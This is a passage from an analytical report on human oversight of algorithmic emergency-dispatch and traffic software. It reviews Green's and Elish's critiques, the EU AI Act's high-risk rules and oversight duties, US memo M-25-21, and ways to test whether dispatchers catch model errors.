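All four premises can hold at once. A traffic operator who rejects a proposed diversion because a water main has burst has information the software lacks, can see the mistake on the map, has a few minutes to act, and can refuse without permission. The premises can also fail together, as when software ranks a waiting call too low and nobody has a reason to look at it.

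### When an oversight rule makes things worse

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some forbid software to decide alone, some require that officials be free to disagree with it, and others call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that nearly all of them assume, without evidence, that people can oversee the software, and that most research suggests they can't.

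His second argument is that a rule of this kind can do harm. An agency may have a tool that makes too many mistakes to run by itself. The rule allows the tool as long as a person reviews its output, so the agency adds a reviewer. The reviewer misses most of the mistakes, but the agency now has an answer for anyone who objects. Without the rule, it might have had to fix the tool or drop it. When someone is harmed, the agency and the supplier can both blame the reviewer.

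Green's argument seems right about tools that are too weak to use alone, but it applies less well to the Swedish risk score. The dispatchers there were poor at correcting the model, but they made better choices when they had it. Their failure at oversight was therefore a reason to ask whether the model was good enough to follow, not a reason to reject it. Green thinks agencies use oversight to avoid that question.

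He proposes that agencies answer it in two stages before they use an algorithm. First, the agency has to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Then the public reviews that justification, and the agency can go ahead only with democratic approval. For a cardiac arrest warning, the first stage would mean showing that dispatchers can tell true warnings from false ones. Accuracy on past recordings wouldn't be enough, as the Copenhagen trial showed.

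The best evidence about oversight comes from giving real staff the model's advice, but the agency needs permission to do that. A sensible version of the proposal would therefore let agencies run simulated calls first, then a small randomised trial, and require the full justification before wider use. The proposal also sets a standard that existing practice doesn't have to meet, so the agency's case should compare the model with the current service.

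Public approval also works only if agencies put their tools forward for review, which Seattle's fire department didn't do with its call-listening software.

### Who gets the blame

The reviewer, as the nearest human operator, can take the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

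Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. An Associated Press story two months later led with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that the control room was badly designed. The operators had made mistakes, but managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. They had also told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Two days before the accident, a worker left some valves closed after a test, and nothing in the control room showed their position.

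Elish chose her two accidents because they illustrate the idea well, so they don't show how often operators take unfair blame. Some investigators look beyond the operators, as the inquiry into London's 1992 collapse did when it described the crews' errors but also criticised the managers and the system's design. But a dispatcher is easy to blame, because the log has her name beside the decision and may not show that a false warning had come up on nearly every shift that month.

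It would be fair to hold each party responsible for what it controlled. The dispatcher can answer for what she heard and what she did about it, and the supplier for the error rate it promised. The managers should answer for the threshold, the number of staff on the shift and the software, because they chose them. Before a centre holds a dispatcher responsible for an override, it should be able to show that she had the time and information to make that decision.

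### Why keep a human final say at all

Green lists unusual cases, due process and public trust as the main reasons people want human discretion in government. None of these reasons depends on people being more accurate than software on average.

Unusual cases are the most practical reason for human oversight. A model has learned from common calls, and its average result in a trial is weak evidence of how it will handle a call coded as "fall" when a heavy object has fallen on someone. A faulty model also repeats the same mistake on every similar call until somebody notices, whereas mistakes vary from person to person. A dispatcher who has to approve each decision at least slows the model down.

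In an emergency, due process means that the caller can argue with someone who has the power to change the outcome. A woman who thinks nobody is taking her husband's snoring seriously can say so to that person. If he dies, his family can ask the same person to explain the decision at an inquest.

Public trust is harder to assess. People may accept a nurse putting them second in the queue but not a program doing so, even if the program is right more often. That preference deserves respect in a democracy, since callers also pay for the service. But callers can act on it only if they know whether a person or a program is deciding, and Seattle's callers didn't know that software was monitoring their calls.

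These are good reasons to give the final say to somebody, but not to someone who can only click "accept". A dispatcher can't give her reasons for a decision if she had none of her own, and it's pointless for the caller to argue with someone who can't change the result.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 5(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI used to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to set priorities for dispatching them, or to triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed guide to this wording.

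On the Commission's reading, a dispatcher's final say makes no difference to whether a system belongs on the list. Human oversight is a duty that comes *with* high-risk status, and a supplier can't avoid that status just by requiring a person's approval. The draft gives many examples:

| What the AI does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sorts 112 calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
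| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker spot a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Alerts the call-taker to an urgent call still waiting in the queue | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and clearly recommends where to put crews | High-risk |
| Interprets weather data to help commanders place firefighters in advance | On the list, but exempt |
| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | Outside |
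| Forecasts floods or fires, with no link to dispatch | Outside |
| Trains staff on simulated emergencies | Outside |

The second row describes a tool much like the one in Copenhagen. The Swedish risk score would also be high-risk because it sets priorities, although neither tool sends an ambulance by itself.

Some of the Commission's distinctions are hard to follow. The wildfire tool and the weather tool both inform people who then decide where firefighters go, but the Commission exempts only the weather tool. It treats that tool's work as a preparatory task, partly because analysts and a commander evaluate the output. Human involvement can therefore help a system qualify for an exemption, even though it can't take the system off the list. An ambulance-positioning tool like Nashville's looks closer to the wildfire tool because it names a vehicle and a station, but a supplier could dispute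 this.

The exemption doesn't cover systems that *profile* people, which means processing personal data to evaluate things like someone's health. It probably doesn't cover the Norwegian stroke model, then, because that model uses the patient's medical history and prescriptions.

Transcription alone falls outside the rules because it doesn't evaluate the call. But the Commission treats transcription and a triage model as a single system if the transcript feeds the model and their joint output influences the decision. So a supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting its product into parts that seem harmless separately.

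The legal status of AI agents on non-emergency lines is less certain. The draft borrows a definition that treats a communication as an emergency one if the caller's purpose is to get help from the emergency services. A woman who mistakenly rings a non-emergency line about her snoring husband has that purpose, so an agent that looks for callers like her is arguably classifying emergency calls. None of the draft's dispatch examples covers a non-emergency line.

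### Roads and supplies

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. Under the Commission's narrow reading, a system counts only if a member state has identified the road authority or other operator using it as critical under a separate EU directive. Two neighbouring cities could therefore use the same traffic-light software, and only one of them might have a high-risk system. A member state may keep the critical status confidential, but a road operator can still write the high-risk requirements into its contract without revealing why.

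The draft classifies software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, and Interstate 24's automatic speed signs would seem to be the same kind of system if they were in Europe. Software that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change is not high-risk. Google's Green Light seems closer to this second kind, because engineers review its recommendations. For road traffic, leaving the action to a person can therefore affect the classification a good deal, despite the general principle.

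The draft also lists as high-risk a translation tool that helps a transport control centre talk to drivers, because communication contributes to safety. It is hard to see why that tool should face stricter rules than one that transcribes 112 calls from panicked people.

Annex III is an exhaustive list, and it does not include emergency supply planning. These duties would therefore usually not apply to a model that forecasts demand for cholera kits, no matter how many patients depend on it.

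### An unfinished guide and a later deadline

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even the final guidelines won't be binding. The general principles part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice and promises separate guidelines on how to comply.

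The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Dispatch software that legally counts as a medical device may come under a different part of the Act, with duties from 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the delay as extra time to prepare, since the core requirements stay the same.

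One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A supplier that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

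Many dispatch centres will have even longer. A system already in use on the start date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public ambulance service could therefore install a model in November 2027 and run it for almost three years before the duties apply. It is unclear whether retraining the model would count as a significant change. In the Swedish trial, only the training data changed, and a supplier would probably call such retraining routine maintenance.

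### What Articles 14, 26 and 27 require

Article 14 requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

**Article 26** requires the dispatch centre or other body that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The body must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a system on the list helps to make decisions about them. That last duty would matter in a case like Seattle's. A call-taker can hardly explain the software to someone whose husband isn't breathing, so a centre would need another way to inform the public.

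**Article 27** requires public bodies to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must cover who could be harmed, how human oversight will work, and what the body will do if things go wrong. The requirement doesn't apply to the critical infrastructure systems in point 2, so road authorities don't have to do the assessment for those systems.

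Together, these articles address the third premise (time and authority) fairly well and the second (recognising errors) partly. They do much less about the other two. No article requires that the dispatcher have information the model lacks, and a dispatcher who can override the model won't necessarily do so, or do so well.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 could come to mean that suppliers must show results, for example that operators catch a certain share of wrong recommendations. But the article sets no such measure, and the standards that might supply one are mostly unfinished. Suppliers of dispatch systems can also generally assess their own compliance, without an outside body checking it.

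Since February 2025, suppliers and users of AI have had a duty concerning their staff's understanding of it. The Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures that support that understanding, and Legal 500 points out that suppliers and users no longer have to guarantee any particular level. A dispatch centre could therefore comply by running a course that leaves dispatchers no better at judging a warning.

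Since August 2026, people in the EU must also be told when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. The rule covers an AI agent that answers a call, but not software that only listens to one.

### Federal rules and local centres in the United States

The nearest American equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. It covers *high-impact* AI, which federal agencies use as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely impact. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train and assess its operators, provide suitable human oversight, and offer people affected by its decisions a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to make existing systems comply or stop using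 them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance when it would seriously obstruct critical work, and small, time-limited pilots can go ahead without meeting every requirement.

Those pilots could resolve the difficulty with Green's proposal, because an agency can gather evidence about oversight before committing itself. The memorandum is closer to his first stage than Article 27 is, because it requires testing as well as a written assessment. It has no equivalent of his second stage, since agencies must seek public feedback but don't need public approval.

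The memorandum applies to federal agencies, but cities, counties and states run nearly all of America's 911 centres. A park service dispatch office in a national park would have to follow it, while a county centre just outside the park would not. A county could write the memorandum's requirements into its own contracts, and a state could make them law for its own centres.

The federal government offers local centres advice. CISA suggests that they write an AI implementation plan, list the data they hold, limit access to it, encrypt it, and assess risks to data and cybersecurity in their plans for keeping the service running. This advice is sensible but mainly about security. A centre could follow all of it without finding out whether its dispatchers ever notice a wrong recommendation.

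NTIA calls AI a decision-support tool, yet some of the uses it recommends leave no decision to a person. In one example, a large building collapses and hundreds of people ring 911. Software identifies where most of the calls are coming from and plays callers in that area a recorded message with safety instructions and evacuation procedures, while callers from elsewhere go straight to a call-taker. The recording may well save lives if the lines are full, but the people nearest to the collapse, including anyone trapped in it, would not reach a human. NTIA's description doesn't include a way for them to get past the message. A centre should insist on one before buying such a system.

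### Rules about presence and rules about proof

None of these rules clearly requires a centre to measure how often its staff correct the model's mistakes:

| Rule | What it requires of people | What evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | They must be able to understand, override and stop the system | The design must allow effective oversight, with no set measure of success |
| AI Act, Article 26 | They must have competence, training and authority | Monitoring and logs of the system |
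| AI Act, Article 27 | The public body must plan their role | A written assessment before first use |
| M-25-21 | Agencies must train and assess them | Tests before use and monitoring afterwards |
| Seattle's AI policy | They must check every output | A racial equity assessment before a new use |
| CISA's advice | Nothing specific | A risk assessment, mainly of data and security |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the US Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 come closest to requiring human oversight that works as a safeguard. Seattle's policy mostly ensures that a person is present, but a dispatcher can check every output and still miss most of the errors. The principle that a person must approve each step, which is popular with suppliers, has the same weakness.

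Without waiting for a law, a centre can put staff through simulated calls with errors planted in some of the model's output, and count how many they correct. Many of the calls should have no planted error, because otherwise a dispatcher who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Even if staff catch all of 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be up to about 10%, by the rule for error-free calls. Staff who know they are in an exercise will probably also be more suspicious than they would be on a real night shift.
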